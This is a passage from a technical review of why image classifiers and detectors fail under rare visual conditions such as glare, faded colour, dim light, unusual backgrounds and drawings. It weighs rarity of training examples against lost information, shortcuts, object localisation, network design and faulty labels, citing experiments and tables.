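The lenient version of the score requires an overlap of 0.5 with the true box, as the ImageNet competition normally did. The strict version averages the results for ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. For a sign 20 pixels square, a box two pixels too far left has an overlap of 0.82 and passes only seven of the ten thresholds. Some signs in the collection measure just 6 by 14 pixels, so a low strict score can come from slightly misplaced boxes as well as missed signs.

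These are the strict scores on the glare pictures:

| Detector | Trained without glare | Trained on glare | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 19.7 | 35.8 | 44.1 |
| Faster R-CNN, Swin transformer | 20.6 | 45.2 | 48.7 |
| Deformable DETR | 24.1 | 40.8 | 46.8 |
| TOOD | 31.2 | 42.6 | 49.8 |
| YOLOv5 | 14.9 | 37.5 | 42.4 |
| YOLOX | 10.0 | 34.6 | 41.1 |
| YOLOv8 | 15.0 | 41.0 | 43.9 |
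| Average | 19.4 | 39.6 | 45.3 |

The paper's text gives 42.3 for the last average, but the seven scores in its table average 45.3. On the lenient measure, the three averages are 34.7, 59.2 and 67.9.

Training on glare doubled the average strict score, but the training sets in the first two columns also differed in other ways. The LISA pictures come from other roads and cameras, and some are greyscale. Detectors trained on the glare pictures therefore also learned what signs look like through the cameras that took those pictures. A third training set, with signs from the same cameras but no glare, would have separated the two effects. The team may have had the material for one, because it discarded 300 of its 463 videos for lacking glare or signs.

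Some test pictures also closely resemble training pictures. About half of the sign types appear in only one video, so the team could not always take a type's training and test pictures from different videos. Because the team saved every fifth frame, a test picture may show the same sign as a training picture from a fraction of a second earlier. A detector could do well on such a picture without having learned anything general about glare.

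The team also added three altered copies of each glare picture, with noise, blur or changed colours, but did not do this for LISA. It tested the LISA-trained detectors only on sign types that occur in both collections, which made their test set smaller, and it is unclear whether this made the test easier or harder. The paper reports no scores for signs without glare, so the 19.4 does not show how much of the difficulty came from the sun.

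These differences could account for much of the 20-point gain, but they don't explain why the detectors' scores varied so much without any training on glare. After training on LISA alone, TOOD scored 57.4 on the lenient measure and YOLOX scored 17.0. TOOD's score was higher than three of the other detectors reached after training on glare. TOOD started from a network already trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, while YOLOX started from random weights. This probably doesn't explain the gap, because Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 also started from a network trained on COCO and scored only 35.3. YOLOv8 scored slightly lower after LISA training when it had a similar start.

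Adding LISA to the glare pictures improved every detector, even though the number of glare pictures stayed the same and their share of the training set fell. The detectors must have learned something from the pictures without glare that was useful under glare, such as the shapes of the signs.

### One filter for several colours

How much training on ordinary pictures helps a network under an unusual condition depends on how much of its learning the network shares between conditions. *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues, 2023) changed this sharing and kept the training data the same, the reverse of the ideal experiment above.

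Their test, long-tailed ColorMNIST, uses handwritten digits in red, green or blue on a grey background. The network has to classify both the digit and the colour, so there are 30 classes. The training set has only 1,514 images, divided very unevenly, with a few common classes and many rare ones. The test set has 250 images of every class, so a network might be trained on many red fours and hardly any green ones, but tested on equal numbers of both.

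Averaged over ten runs, an ordinary convolutional network classified 71.6% of the test images correctly. A network of about the same size that shares shape information across colours reached 91.4%, with the largest gains on the rare classes. Those classes were just as rare for both networks, so about 20 of the ordinary network's 28 points of error came from the combination of rare examples and a design that made poor use of the common ones.

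The team repeated the test with a weighted loss, which counts images from rare classes more heavily. With 30 classes and 1,514 images, each image in a class with five examples gets a weight of about 10. This cancels the effect described at the start, where rare images have little influence on the average loss. The results hardly changed. At least in this small test, the trouble was that there were too few rare images to learn a shape from, not that they had too little influence on the loss.

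The network does this sharing by shifting the hue of its filters. Hue, the property that distinguishes red from green and blue, can be treated as an angle on a circle, with the three colours 120 degrees apart. A shift of 120 degrees therefore turns red into green, green into blue and blue into red. In the first layer, the network learns one filter $\psi$ and applies it in three versions, with its colour weights shifted by 0, 120 and 240 degrees.

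If the learned filter detects edges in the red channel, the other two versions detect the same edges in the green and blue channels. A red digit might produce responses of 1, 0 and 0 at some position, and a green digit of the same shape produces 0, 1 and 0. The values are the same and only their order has changed. This follows from a property of rotations. If $H$ shifts the hue of a pixel $x$, then

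$$(Hx)\cdot\psi = x\cdot(H^{-1}\psi)$$

so shifting the colour of the image has the same effect as shifting the filter the other way, and the network already contains that shifted filter. Later layers treat the three responses alike and keep track of their order. A shape learned from red digits then works for green ones, and the order still shows which colour the digit had.

This is called equivariance, which means that a change in the input produces a predictable change in the output. Invariance is stricter and means that the output doesn't change at all. It would be useless here because a network that ignores colour can't tell a red four from a green four. An ordinary network given grey versions of the digits got only 24.2% right.

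Since colour is part of the label in this test, it is not a visual condition in the strict sense. Lengyel and colleagues therefore also shifted the hues of photographs, which leaves the label the same. They trained ResNet-18 with and without shared filters in the first half of the network, and with and without random colour changes during training. The table gives the accuracy on 102 kinds of flower and on ImageNet:

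| Training | Flowers, original | Flowers, shifted | ImageNet, original | ImageNet, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 66.8% | 13.4% | 69.7% | 54.7% |
| Shared filters | 68.4% | 33.3% | 70.0% | 62.3% |
| Ordinary, random colours | 68.8% | 68.4% | 69.4% | 67.1% |
| Shared filters, random colours | 71.7% | 71.4% | 69.4% | 68.7% |

Comparing the first and third rows comes close to the ideal experiment, because the photographs, classes and network are the same and only the training colours differ. On the flowers, training with random colours raised accuracy on shifted hues by 55 points and did not lower it on the original pictures. Shared filters alone helped much less, since three versions of a filter cover only three points on the circle of hues. In this case, training on the condition removed nearly all the errors the condition had caused, although the ImageNet-X tests suggested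 that such augmentation can have side effects on other conditions.

### Faded colour and dim light

Glare and fading change saturation and brightness more than hue, and neither of these wraps around as hue does. An earlier network by Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette represented saturation as a position on a line. If a pixel has a saturation of 0.8 and the network raises it by 0.5, the value stops at 1. Lowering it by 0.5 then gives 0.5 instead of 0.8, so the shift loses information.

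Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance*, solve this by placing saturation on a circle. For values from 0 to 1, their mapping amounts to

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sin\theta$$

A saturation of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. Shifting the angle by 90 degrees gives 127 degrees, or a saturation of 0.9, and shifting it back restores exactly 0.8. However, most values occur at two angles, so some shifted versions can be redundant. The team does the same for brightness.

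They tested the design on Camelyon17, a collection of images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals. The networks trained on three hospitals and were tested on another. The hospitals prepare and photograph tissue differently, and the team found that saturation varies between them. All the networks had 23.5 million weights, and the errors are averages over five runs:

| What the network shares across | Error at the new hospital |
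|---|---|
| Nothing (ResNet-50) | 28.9% |
| Hue | 27.5% |
| Brightness | 21.9% |
| Saturation | 12.1% |
| All three | 20.0% |

Sharing across saturation cut the error by more than half, while sharing across hue made almost no difference. This gain required no additional training images, so most of ResNet-50's error at the new hospital was avoidable with the existing ones. Sharing across all three properties did worse than sharing across saturation alone, probably because a network with the same number of weights must have fewer filters if it has more versions of each.

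The tests on faded photographs were less one-sided. Yang and colleagues lowered the saturation of six collections by 0.5. On Caltech-101, which covers 101 kinds of object, this raised an ordinary ResNet's error from 32.7% to 56.3%. Sharing across hue and saturation reduced the error to 40.0%, but training an ordinary ResNet with AugMix, the blend of altered copies that had barely helped on ImageNet-A, reduced it to 35.5%. Yang and colleagues write that their networks were consistently better than such augmentation, but their table contradicts this for Caltech-101. On STL-10, another set of photographs, the network that shares across saturation had the lowest error on faded pictures, 21.0%, which was about the same as its 21.5% on the originals. The ordinary ResNet's error was 30.3% on the faded pictures but 18.6% on the originals, so sharing made the network less accurate in ordinary conditions.

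The result for brightness was similar only in dim light. The team trained networks on grey pictures of objects in medium light and tested them in dimmer and brighter light. An ordinary ResNet-18 misclassified 8.3% in medium light, 37.7% in dim light and 33.9% in bright light. The best network with shared brightness filters cut the error in dim light to 11.1%, but it still misclassified 24.3% in bright light. Strong light may have clipped some of the detail, which could explain the remaining errors, but the team did not examine the cause.

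### When ordinary pictures can stand in for rare ones

These results suggest that rarity does harm only to the extent that a network fails to share what it has learned. A simple model makes this concrete. If a class has $n_c$ training images with the condition and $n_o$ without it, and each ordinary image is worth a fraction $s$ of an image with the condition, the network in effect has

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n_c + s\,n_o$$

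examples to learn from. A condition found in 1% of a class with 1,300 images has 13 images of its own. If $s$ is 0, the network has to manage with those 13. If $s$ is 0.1, it has the equivalent of about 142, and if $s$ is 1, it has all 1,300 and rarity does no harm at all. The fraction is an illustration, not something these experiments measured, and it would differ from one network and condition to another.

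The model can explain several earlier results. Equally rare factors in ImageNet-X can have very different error rates if networks share more across some of them than across others. TOOD and YOLOX can differ under glare even though neither was trained on it. Mixed training can raise the score on glare pictures even though it lowers their share of the training data. But $s$ applies only to the part of the error that examples can remove, not to the detail lost through clipping.

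### Training on one distortion at a time

Training an ordinary network on one kind of image change sometimes gives almost no benefit on another, even when the two look alike. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people and networks on 16 broad categories, such as dog, car and chair, under twelve kinds of distortion. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second. They did better than three standard networks on nearly every distortion, though people and networks did about equally well on grey pictures and the gap was small for low contrast.

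The team then trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch, each on one distortion, and tested them on all the others. Every network did much better than the human participants on the distortion it was trained on. The human error rate is therefore only an upper limit on the irreducible error, and this limit can be far too high for heavily distorted pictures.

Salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white, and uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel. People find the two much alike, but a network trained on either one scored close to the chance level of 6% on the other. One possible reason is that they call for different filters. Averaging neighbouring pixels removes much of the small variation that uniform noise adds, but the extreme pixels in salt-and-pepper noise can still distort the average.

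Training on a variety of distortions did not solve the problem of errors on a distortion left out of training. Two further networks each trained on every distortion in the set except one of the two types of noise. They did well on all eight distortions they had trained on, so learning one distortion need not make a network worse at another. On the noise left out, they got only 11% to 14% right, while a network trained on that noise got more than 70%. The lack of training examples therefore caused at least 56 percentage points of error.

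This strongly supports the third premise of the rarity explanation, that rarity causes the excess error, but only in narrow circumstances. The noise was artificial, and it was absent from the training set, not just rare. Photographs with real glare may also resemble ordinary photographs more than photographs with strong noise do.

The experiment matters for glare because the word covers several effects. Gray and colleagues describe four kinds in their videos: a clear sun, a sun among bright clouds, a sun hidden by clouds, and interference from the camera's settings. A detector that has learned to handle one kind may still fail on another. The team's results can't show whether this happens, because it did not label the pictures by kind, considering the categories subjective and overlapping. Fine-tuning on part of ImageNet-A may have done little for the rest because that dataset also mixes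 different effects.

Geirhos and colleagues also found that a ResNet-152 trained on ordinary photographs classified almost every picture as a bottle when strong uniform noise was added. The noise was absent from every class in training, so the training data did not link it with bottles, and class frequency did not fully explain the preference. A condition that is equally rare in every class can therefore still push a network towards a particular wrong answer. The experiment did not record how confident the network was in these answers.

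### What made CLIP more robust

No one can train a model on every distortion in advance, but a web-scale collection may contain examples of many. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, lost much less accuracy than earlier models on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. It differed from them in several ways at once: it trained on 400 million images, they came from across the web, and it learned from captions instead of class labels.

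Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested these differences one by one. They needed a measure that does not simply reward better models, because a model that does well on ImageNet tends to do well on other pictures too. They used effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

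Here $\text{acc}_1$ is the accuracy of model $f$ on ImageNet, $\text{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the unfamiliar pictures, and $\beta$ predicts the second from the first, based on models trained only on ImageNet. Those models typically lose 12 points on ImageNetV2, a newer set of test photographs for the same classes, while CLIP loses about 6. For a model that scores 75% on ImageNet, $\beta$ therefore predicts 63% on the new set. If the model scores 69%, its effective robustness is 6 points.

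Training on captions did not in itself make the network more robust. The team recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's training images. It then trained one network on these texts and another on the usual class labels, using the same images. The two were about equally robust, and both were much less robust than CLIP.

In the opposite test, the team removed most of the language from a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr pictures, on which CLIP-style training does produce robust models. They trained a network first on the pictures alone, then as an ordinary classifier on the 11% whose captions contained exactly one ImageNet class name. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the unfamiliar test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP training on the full captions. The two models had similar effective robustness.

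The number of images was not the cause either. Earlier work had found that training on a random subset of a collection lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. A random subset contains fewer examples of every condition, but in the same proportions. This is some evidence that the mix of training images affects the accuracy gap between ordinary and unusual images, while the number of training images affects accuracy on both.

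Fang and colleagues concluded that a more diverse mix of training images explained almost all of CLIP's robustness. Their experiments support this for the models they trained, which were much smaller than OpenAI's. A year later, *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still described the cause as an open question. The diversity explanation also leaves open whether CLIP's training data contained pictures much like the test pictures, or whether the variety of its training pictures taught it features that work on kinds of picture it had never seen.

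### Removing close matches, then a whole kind of picture

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested the first possibility with LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. They first found that CLIP correctly classified 35% of test sketches with no similar picture in LAION and up to 69% of those with a duplicate there. This correlation alone would suggest that CLIP's accuracy depends heavily on close matches.

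The team then removed the close matches from LAION. For each test picture, it found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test picture than that one. The remaining images included no closer matches to the test pictures than ImageNet does. A new CLIP model trained on them was less accurate on some test sets, but its accuracy stayed high overall. The correlation between similarity and accuracy had been misleading, perhaps because pictures with many close matches tend to show common objects drawn in a standard way, which are easier to recognise anyway.

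However, deleting close matches leaves other images of the same condition in the training data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, found that drawings, paintings and similar images still made up about 12% of the reduced collection, down from 14%. They made up only about 1% of ImageNet's training set. CLIP could have learned from the remaining images how drawings in general differ from photographs.

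The researchers therefore removed the whole category. They labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand, trained a program to separate photographs from drawings, and set it strictly enough that about 98% of the images it accepted were photographs. This left 57 million images. A CLIP model trained on them did noticeably worse on drawings than one trained on the mixed collection. The researchers concluded that much of CLIP's apparent ability to handle unfamiliar kinds of picture came from training on those kinds.

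Together, the two experiments show that the model needed other pictures of the same kind as the test pictures, but not near copies of them. In the simple model, a drawing of a dog helps with a drawing of a candle, while photographs of candles are only a partial substitute. The photograph collection was less than a third the size of the one it came from, but according to the earlier work, size alone should not have widened the gap between photographs and drawings.

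Drawings differ from photographs far more than a photograph with glare differs from one without it, so this result may not hold for lighting. Researchers could still use the same method by training a program to recognise glare, dividing LAION with it, and then adding back different numbers of images with glare. If 1% of the images have glare, a random sample of 19,000 would contain only about 190 examples, so they would have to find more to train the program.

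Comparing finished models can't replace such an experiment, because recent models differ from older ones in size and design as well as in training data. The recent models do far better on ImageNet-A but still make errors on badly exposed photographs and on objects shown beside something unusual.

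## Causes of error other than rarity

A network can fail on photographs with glare for reasons that have little to do with how many such photographs it trained on. The glare may hide the object completely. The network may rely on a misleading cue or fail to pick out the object from its surroundings. Its design may be at fault, or the photograph may be mislabeled, so that a correct answer is counted as an error. Researchers have found evidence for all of these causes, but defenders of the rarity explanation have an answer to most of them.

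### Lost information

Clipping or deep shadow can remove an object's detail. The resulting errors are irreducible, but they still raise the error rate that researchers measure.

Camera traps, which photograph wildlife when heat or movement triggers them, take many pictures in which the animal is hard to identify. Beery and colleagues studied 57,868 photographs from 20 locations in the American Southwest, with 15 classes such as bobcat and coyote. Many are dark or blurred, or show only part of an animal. The cameras take up to five pictures about a second apart, so biologists who cannot identify an animal in one picture often look at a clearer one from the same series. The poor picture then gets a correct label that perhaps nobody could have worked out from that picture alone.

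Other evidence is that adjusting the camera raised accuracy on the screen pictures more than training the network did. Baek, Park and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 partly on real photographs taken with varied settings, which raised its accuracy from 49.6% to 55.8%. Baek, Han and colleagues left the network unchanged and used its confidence to choose among 27 camera settings, as they did for the prints. This raised accuracy from 50.4% with the average setting to 78.6%.

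The comparison puts training at a disadvantage, because the fine-tuning used photographs of only five original pictures per class, while ImageNet has about 1,300. Rarity could also explain why adjusting the camera helped. Baek, Park and colleagues concluded that the best photographs contain the features a network has learned from its training data. If they are right, changing the exposure helps by turning a rare kind of picture into a common one.

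DINOv2-g's results show that lost detail accounts for at most 16 of ResNet-50's 68 points of error on the screen pictures taken with automatic exposure.

People did better than ordinary networks on most of the distortions that Geirhos and colleagues tested, which also suggests that much of the evidence was still in the pictures and the networks failed to use it.

No comparable test of people exists for real changes of light and exposure. Baek, Han and colleagues report that, under three kinds of lighting, a ResNet-50 trained with heavy augmentation scored 64% to 67% on photographs selected by the network's confidence, many of which looked too dark or too bright to a person. It scored only 20% to 49% on photographs with automatic or more natural-looking exposure. As with the pale screen photographs, however, the team relied on its own impression of what people can see.

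Poor visibility can also cause more errors when the surroundings are unfamiliar. Beery and colleagues trained detectors on pictures from ten of the camera locations and tested them at those ten and nine new ones. On single pictures, one detector had a mean average precision of 77.1 at the familiar locations and 70.2 at the new ones. When the team used only the most confident detection from each series of pictures, the scores were 84.8 and 84.1. So the new locations were a disadvantage mainly when the picture was poor. The detector may have learned what the familiar locations look like when empty, which would make a faint animal easier to notice there. If so, training on a condition helps a network use weak evidence, as the rarity explanation predicts.

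### Shortcuts from common pictures

A classifier can also fail under a rare condition because of what it learned from common pictures, for example by treating grass as evidence of a cow.

Camera traps are well suited to studying such shortcuts. Each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes, and each location has its own mix of species. A network that recognises the location can therefore make a good guess at the animal. Beery and colleagues trained classifiers on whole pictures and on pictures cropped to the animal, with these error rates:

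| | Familiar locations | New locations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% | 22.0 points |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% | 11.4 points |

Cropping halved the gap, which suggests that the background caused a good part of it. But cropping also enlarged the animals, which may explain some of the reduction. The remaining gap must come from something inside the crop, such as the lighting, the type of camera or the strip of scenery around the animal.

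More pictures from the same locations did little to close the gap. With a quarter, half and all of the training pictures, accuracy on cropped animals at new locations was 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4%. Beery and colleagues estimate that a class needs about 10,000 training pictures to have the same error rate at new locations as it has with 500 at familiar ones. In the simple model of effective examples, a picture from another location would then count as about a twentieth of one from the right location. This figure is rough because the lines used for the estimate fit the data loosely. *WildIng* (2026) tests its model on these photographs and on others from the Serengeti to see how well it works when the region changes.

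A new location changes the lighting and the camera as well as the background. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues changed only the background. They grouped ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. In one test set, each new background came from another picture of the same class, and in another it came from a picture of a random class. Both sets have the same flaws from cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them measures how much a network depends on the background.

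A ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes scored 89.9% with backgrounds from the same class and 75.6% with random ones. Networks trained on backgrounds alone classified 40% to 50% of the pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background caused a network to assign the picture to the background's class, though most backgrounds were much less misleading.

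Xiao and colleagues then varied the number of training pictures by a factor of 16 while keeping the mix the same. Accuracy rose with more pictures, but the gap hardly changed. They also trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, and the gap almost disappeared. This network was 17.3 percentage points more accurate on random backgrounds than one trained on the original pictures, though somewhat less accurate on ordinary pictures.

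The errors therefore depended much more on the mix of training pictures than on their number. But one could argue that the shortcut persisted only because its counterexamples, such as dogs on backgrounds typical of insects, were rare. Random backgrounds made these counterexamples common. On this view, rare combinations cause errors through the shortcut, so the rarity and shortcut explanations are compatible.

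An experiment can test whether errors depend on the number of counterexamples to a shortcut or on their share of the training data. The Waterbirds training set has only 56 pictures of waterbirds on land. Suppose researchers delete other pictures until every combination of bird and background has 56. The network then has the same number of waterbirds on land to learn from, but the background no longer predicts the bird. If it now makes fewer errors on waterbirds on land, the earlier errors came from relying on the background as a shortcut. If it doesn't, the cause was probably too few examples.

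Deleting so many pictures would also leave the network too little data to learn good filters, so it is better to rebalance the data only when training the final, classifying part. In *Change is Hard*, this reduced errors from shortcuts but not errors from scarcity alone, so the two are separate causes, at least in some datasets.

Mismatched backgrounds still caused errors in late 2026, when *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reported that recognition declines steadily as an object's surroundings become less related to it in meaning. The study also tests objects on plain black or white backgrounds as a control. This is useful because a plain background can be as rare in training as a mismatched one but does not suggest another class.

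### Texture as a shortcut

Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, argue that the errors on ImageNet-A come from using texture as a shortcut. They ran ResNet-50 on 362,880 generated images of 56 textures, such as grids and waffle patterns. The network labelled more than 25,000 of these as objects with over 96% confidence. Texture alone can therefore make a network very confident, even when the image contains none of the objects it was trained to recognize.

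The team's main claim is that over 90% of the photographs in ImageNet-A contain a texture other than the usual one for the correct class. This is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because the team inferred each photograph's texture from the network's own output. The team compared the network's class probabilities for the photograph with its typical responses to the 56 textures and chose the closest match.

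If ResNet-50 labels a photograph of a lizard "honeycomb", its output will resemble its response to honeycomb textures, whatever the photograph looks like, so the method will probably find a honeycomb texture. Nearly every misclassified photograph will therefore appear to have the wrong texture. If ImageNet's 1,000 classes were spread evenly over the 56 textures, a random wrong label would correspond to a different texture from the correct label about 98% of the time.

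Hoak and colleagues checked their method with ten graduate students, who chose one of four textures for each of 200 photographs. The students agreed with the method 61% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. These were ordinary ImageNet photographs, most of which ResNet-50 classifies correctly, so the check does not show that the method works on misclassified ones.

The same flaw weakens a result that would otherwise support the rarity explanation. Hoak and colleagues found that networks were more accurate on images whose assigned texture was common within the class. But when a network classifies an image correctly, its output resembles its usual output for that class, so the method tends to assign the class's usual texture. The correlation would therefore appear even if texture had no effect on accuracy.

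An earlier experiment also counts against texture as the main cause. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A stayed at about 2% after training with textures from paintings, which should make a network rely less on the texture of objects. Texture may still cause the errors on individual photographs.

### Failure to find the object

Clutter may cause errors because the network never separates the object from its surroundings, as with the candle on a restaurant table. Li and colleagues examined heatmaps for 100 random photographs from ImageNet-A. In about 70% of the misclassified photographs, the highlighted area did not overlap the object.

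The team then built detectors from several classifiers and used each detector's most confident box as its answer. The table gives the accuracy on ImageNet-A:

| Network | Classifier | With a detector |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3.9% | 10.2% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 7.4% | 22.3% |
| ResNeXt-101 with SE blocks | 15.3% | 22.2% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.1% | 45.7% |

The first three classifiers and the detectors received pictures of the same size, so higher resolution does not explain the gains. But the detectors learned from 110,664 ImageNet pictures in which people had drawn a box around an object, and the classifiers never used those boxes. For EfficientNet-B7, the team lacked the resources to train a full detector. Instead, a ResNeXt-101 detector proposed 20 regions, EfficientNet-B7 classified each, and the team used the most confident answer. This method still relied on a detector trained with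 boxes, although EfficientNet-B7 itself had no training on them.

SE blocks, which let a network strengthen some feature maps and weaken others depending on the image, offer some evidence that a network can do without bounding boxes. Adding them doubled ResNeXt-101's accuracy as a classifier but did not improve the detector. Li and colleagues suggest that SE blocks and detection both reduce the influence of the background, so combining them brings little extra benefit.

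To test the idea without a detector, the team had ten volunteers draw boxes around the objects in ImageNet-A, then gave networks only what was inside the boxes. Accuracy rose from 0% to 25.2% for ResNet-50, from 5.9% to 34.8% for ResNeXt-101, and from 38.1% to 49.3% for EfficientNet-B7.

Cropping removes the background but also enlarges the object, because the crop is scaled up to fill the network's input. Li and colleagues separated the two effects for ResNet-50 by removing the background while keeping the object at about its original size. This gave an accuracy of 16.9%, so about two thirds of the gain came from removing the background and one third from the enlargement.

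The photographs in ImageNet-A were selected because this network misclassified them, so its starting accuracy of 0% exaggerates the gain, though probably only slightly. The team did not measure this effect by testing a harmless change, such as shifting the picture slightly.

Background also can't explain all the errors. In 2,140 of the 7,373 cropped photographs, the object spanned more than half of the frame in at least one direction. ResNet-50 classified only 12% of these correctly after cropping at the original size, compared with 24% for objects half as large. Doubling the size of 868 very small objects, which spanned between a sixteenth and an eighth of the frame, raised accuracy on them from 7.6% to 27.5%.

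Li and colleagues then tested people on photographs in which background played a smaller part. They cropped each photograph so that the object filled about its usual share of an ImageNet picture, and kept 3,286 in which ResNet-50 could not recognise the object even in a tight crop. Four people studied three examples of each of the 200 classes, and two of them took the test after scoring at least 90% on ordinary ImageNet pictures. These two labelled 600 of the difficult photographs and got 79.5% and 76.7% right. The best network, a version of EfficientNet-B7, got 49.6% of the full set right.

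Based on the better annotator's error, the irreducible error is about 20% or less, so at least 30 points of the best network's error were avoidable. The comparison favours people, though, because the team selected photographs on which a network had failed. Both annotators failed on only 47 of the 600 photographs (8%). The networks also did worse on photographs that the annotators found difficult, so some of these may contain little evidence for either people or networks to use.

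Rarity could explain why classifiers fail to find objects. ImageNet's training pictures are mostly clear close-ups, and with few small objects in clutter, they do little to train a network to ignore backgrounds. Xiao's team trained a network to do so by using random backgrounds, without bounding boxes. Adding cluttered pictures to the training set might have the same effect, but Li and colleagues did not try this.

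### Networks that learn different things from the same pictures

If rarity alone determined the errors, networks trained on the same pictures should fail about equally often under the same condition. Baek, Han and colleagues tested several networks trained on ImageNet's usual 1.3 million pictures. The table compares their accuracy on the original pictures with that on photographs of a screen taken with automatic exposure:

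| Network | Weights | Original pictures | Automatic exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 86.0% | 32.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 60 million | 87.8% | 41.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5 million | 88.2% | 51.8% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 12 million | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| SwinV2-B, a transformer | 88 million | 91.9% | 60.0% |

EfficientNet-B3 was only 2 points more accurate than ResNet-50 on the original pictures but 30 points more accurate on the badly exposed ones. It was also slightly more accurate on the badly exposed pictures than SwinV2-B, which has seven times as many weights. These were published networks whose training procedures probably differed, so design may not explain the whole difference. But the networks were trained on the same pictures, so the number of badly exposed training pictures cannot explain it. Res2Net's advantage on ImageNet-A and the differences that PromptAttack found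 between networks support the same conclusion.

Different methods also make different mistakes on ordinary photographs. In *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC*, Anderson, Gwilliam and colleagues (2020) studied fine-grained visual categorisation (FGVC), the task of separating very similar classes. They trained five methods to distinguish 200 bird species, using the same 5,875 pictures for each. The best method was wrong on about 490 of the 5,661 test pictures, but all five methods were wrong on only 192. At least one other method identified the species correctly in about 60% of the best method's errors.

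Random variation in training partly explains why classifiers get different pictures wrong. When a single method was trained five times, all five copies misclassified the same 4% to 7% of the pictures, depending on the method. For five different methods, the share that all of them misclassified was 3.4%, so differences between the methods reduced shared errors more than retraining alone did.

Anderson and colleagues sorted the 192 remaining pictures by eye. Some showed species that even people confuse, some had the bird off to one side or next to other animals, and some were blurred or badly lit. Others showed a pose or background the team thought was rare in the training pictures. One showed a pomarine jaeger, a seabird, in a pose the team believed was missing from them entirely. The team did not count the training pictures in each pose, so rarity is only a plausible guess even for this group.

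Design seems to matter less for the kinds of errors that networks make on ordinary ImageNet pictures. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2023) automatically sorted the errors of 962 models. A model's overall accuracy largely predicted its mix of errors, whatever its design. Tests on ordinary pictures may therefore not reveal the large differences between designs under bad exposure.

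Networks differ in their error rates on the same rare condition, so rarity alone does not determine the error rate, though it may still contribute. More pictures with the condition would help a poorly designed network but might make no difference to a well-designed one. Either adding pictures or improving the design could then remove the same errors, so it would be arbitrary to name only rarity or only the design as the cause.

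### Faulty labels

A classifier's answer can be counted as an error even when it correctly names an object in the image, because the labels may omit that object. Peychev and colleagues report that such missing labels explain up to 60% of a model's apparent errors on ImageNet.

They also summarise an audit from 2022, in which Vasudevan and colleagues had a panel of experts examine 676 apparent mistakes of a large vision transformer:

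| Experts' verdict | Mistakes |
|---|---|
| Answer was correct, or the label was wrong or unclear | 298 |
| Model chose a very similar class | 242 |
| Model named the nearest class for an object that is not on the list | 54 |
| Something in the picture suggested another class | 52 |
| Object was an untypical example of its class | 30 |

About 44% of the mistakes were not clearly mistakes. Of the remaining 378, only 8% involved an atypical example, the category closest to rarity, while 14% involved a misleading association. Rarity appears to be a minor cause of error for this model and these pictures.

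Rarity may play a larger role than the figures show, because the experts mostly sorted errors by which classes the model confused, not by why it confused them. A French horn photographed from an unusual angle may look like a cornet, and the mistake would count as a confusion of similar classes. The automatic procedure used by Peychev's team assigned 13 of the 30 untypical examples to that category.

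The share of errors that involved untypical examples does not give the error rate on such examples, because the experts did not count how many of all the pictures were untypical. The same limitation applies to GoogLeNet's errors on filtered photographs. The audit also had no category for lighting, so it cannot show how many mistakes involved glare or shadow.

Labelling problems are a poor explanation for the failures on ImageNet-A. When Li's volunteers prepared the photographs for cropping, the team removed only 127 of the 7,500, or 1.7%. These included pictures with objects from several classes and one labelled "ambulance" that shows no ambulance.

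About 4% of the original labels on the bird pictures were wrong. When Anderson and colleagues used corrected labels for both training and testing, and removed pictures of species that were not on the list, accuracy rose by 2 to 3 percentage points for every method. This removed roughly a quarter of the errors. Such faults in a dataset can also make rare conditions look harder than they are, as may have happened in ImageNet-X.

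### What each cause predicts

Several causes predict the same result in any one test, so separating them takes a combination of tests. The table shows what to expect if each cause acted alone:

| Cause | Add training data | Crop to the object | Change the model but not its data | Test people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarity | Errors fall if the new pictures show the condition | Little change, unless the background is what is rare | Errors fall if the new model learns more from ordinary pictures | People do well |
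| Lost information | Little change | Little change | Little change | People usually fail too |
| Shortcut | Errors fall if the new pictures break the association, but not with more of the same mix | Errors fall if the misleading cue is outside the crop | Errors fall if the new model relies less on the cue | People do well |
| Failure to find the object | Errors fall if the new pictures have boxes or teach the model to ignore backgrounds | Errors fall sharply | Errors fall if the new model can single out the object | People do well |
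| Network design | Errors may fall, but more slowly than with a better design | Depends on the weakness | Errors fall | People do well |
| Faulty labels | Little change, unless the new data teach the model the same faults | Little change, unless the crop removes other objects | Little change | People disagree with the label |
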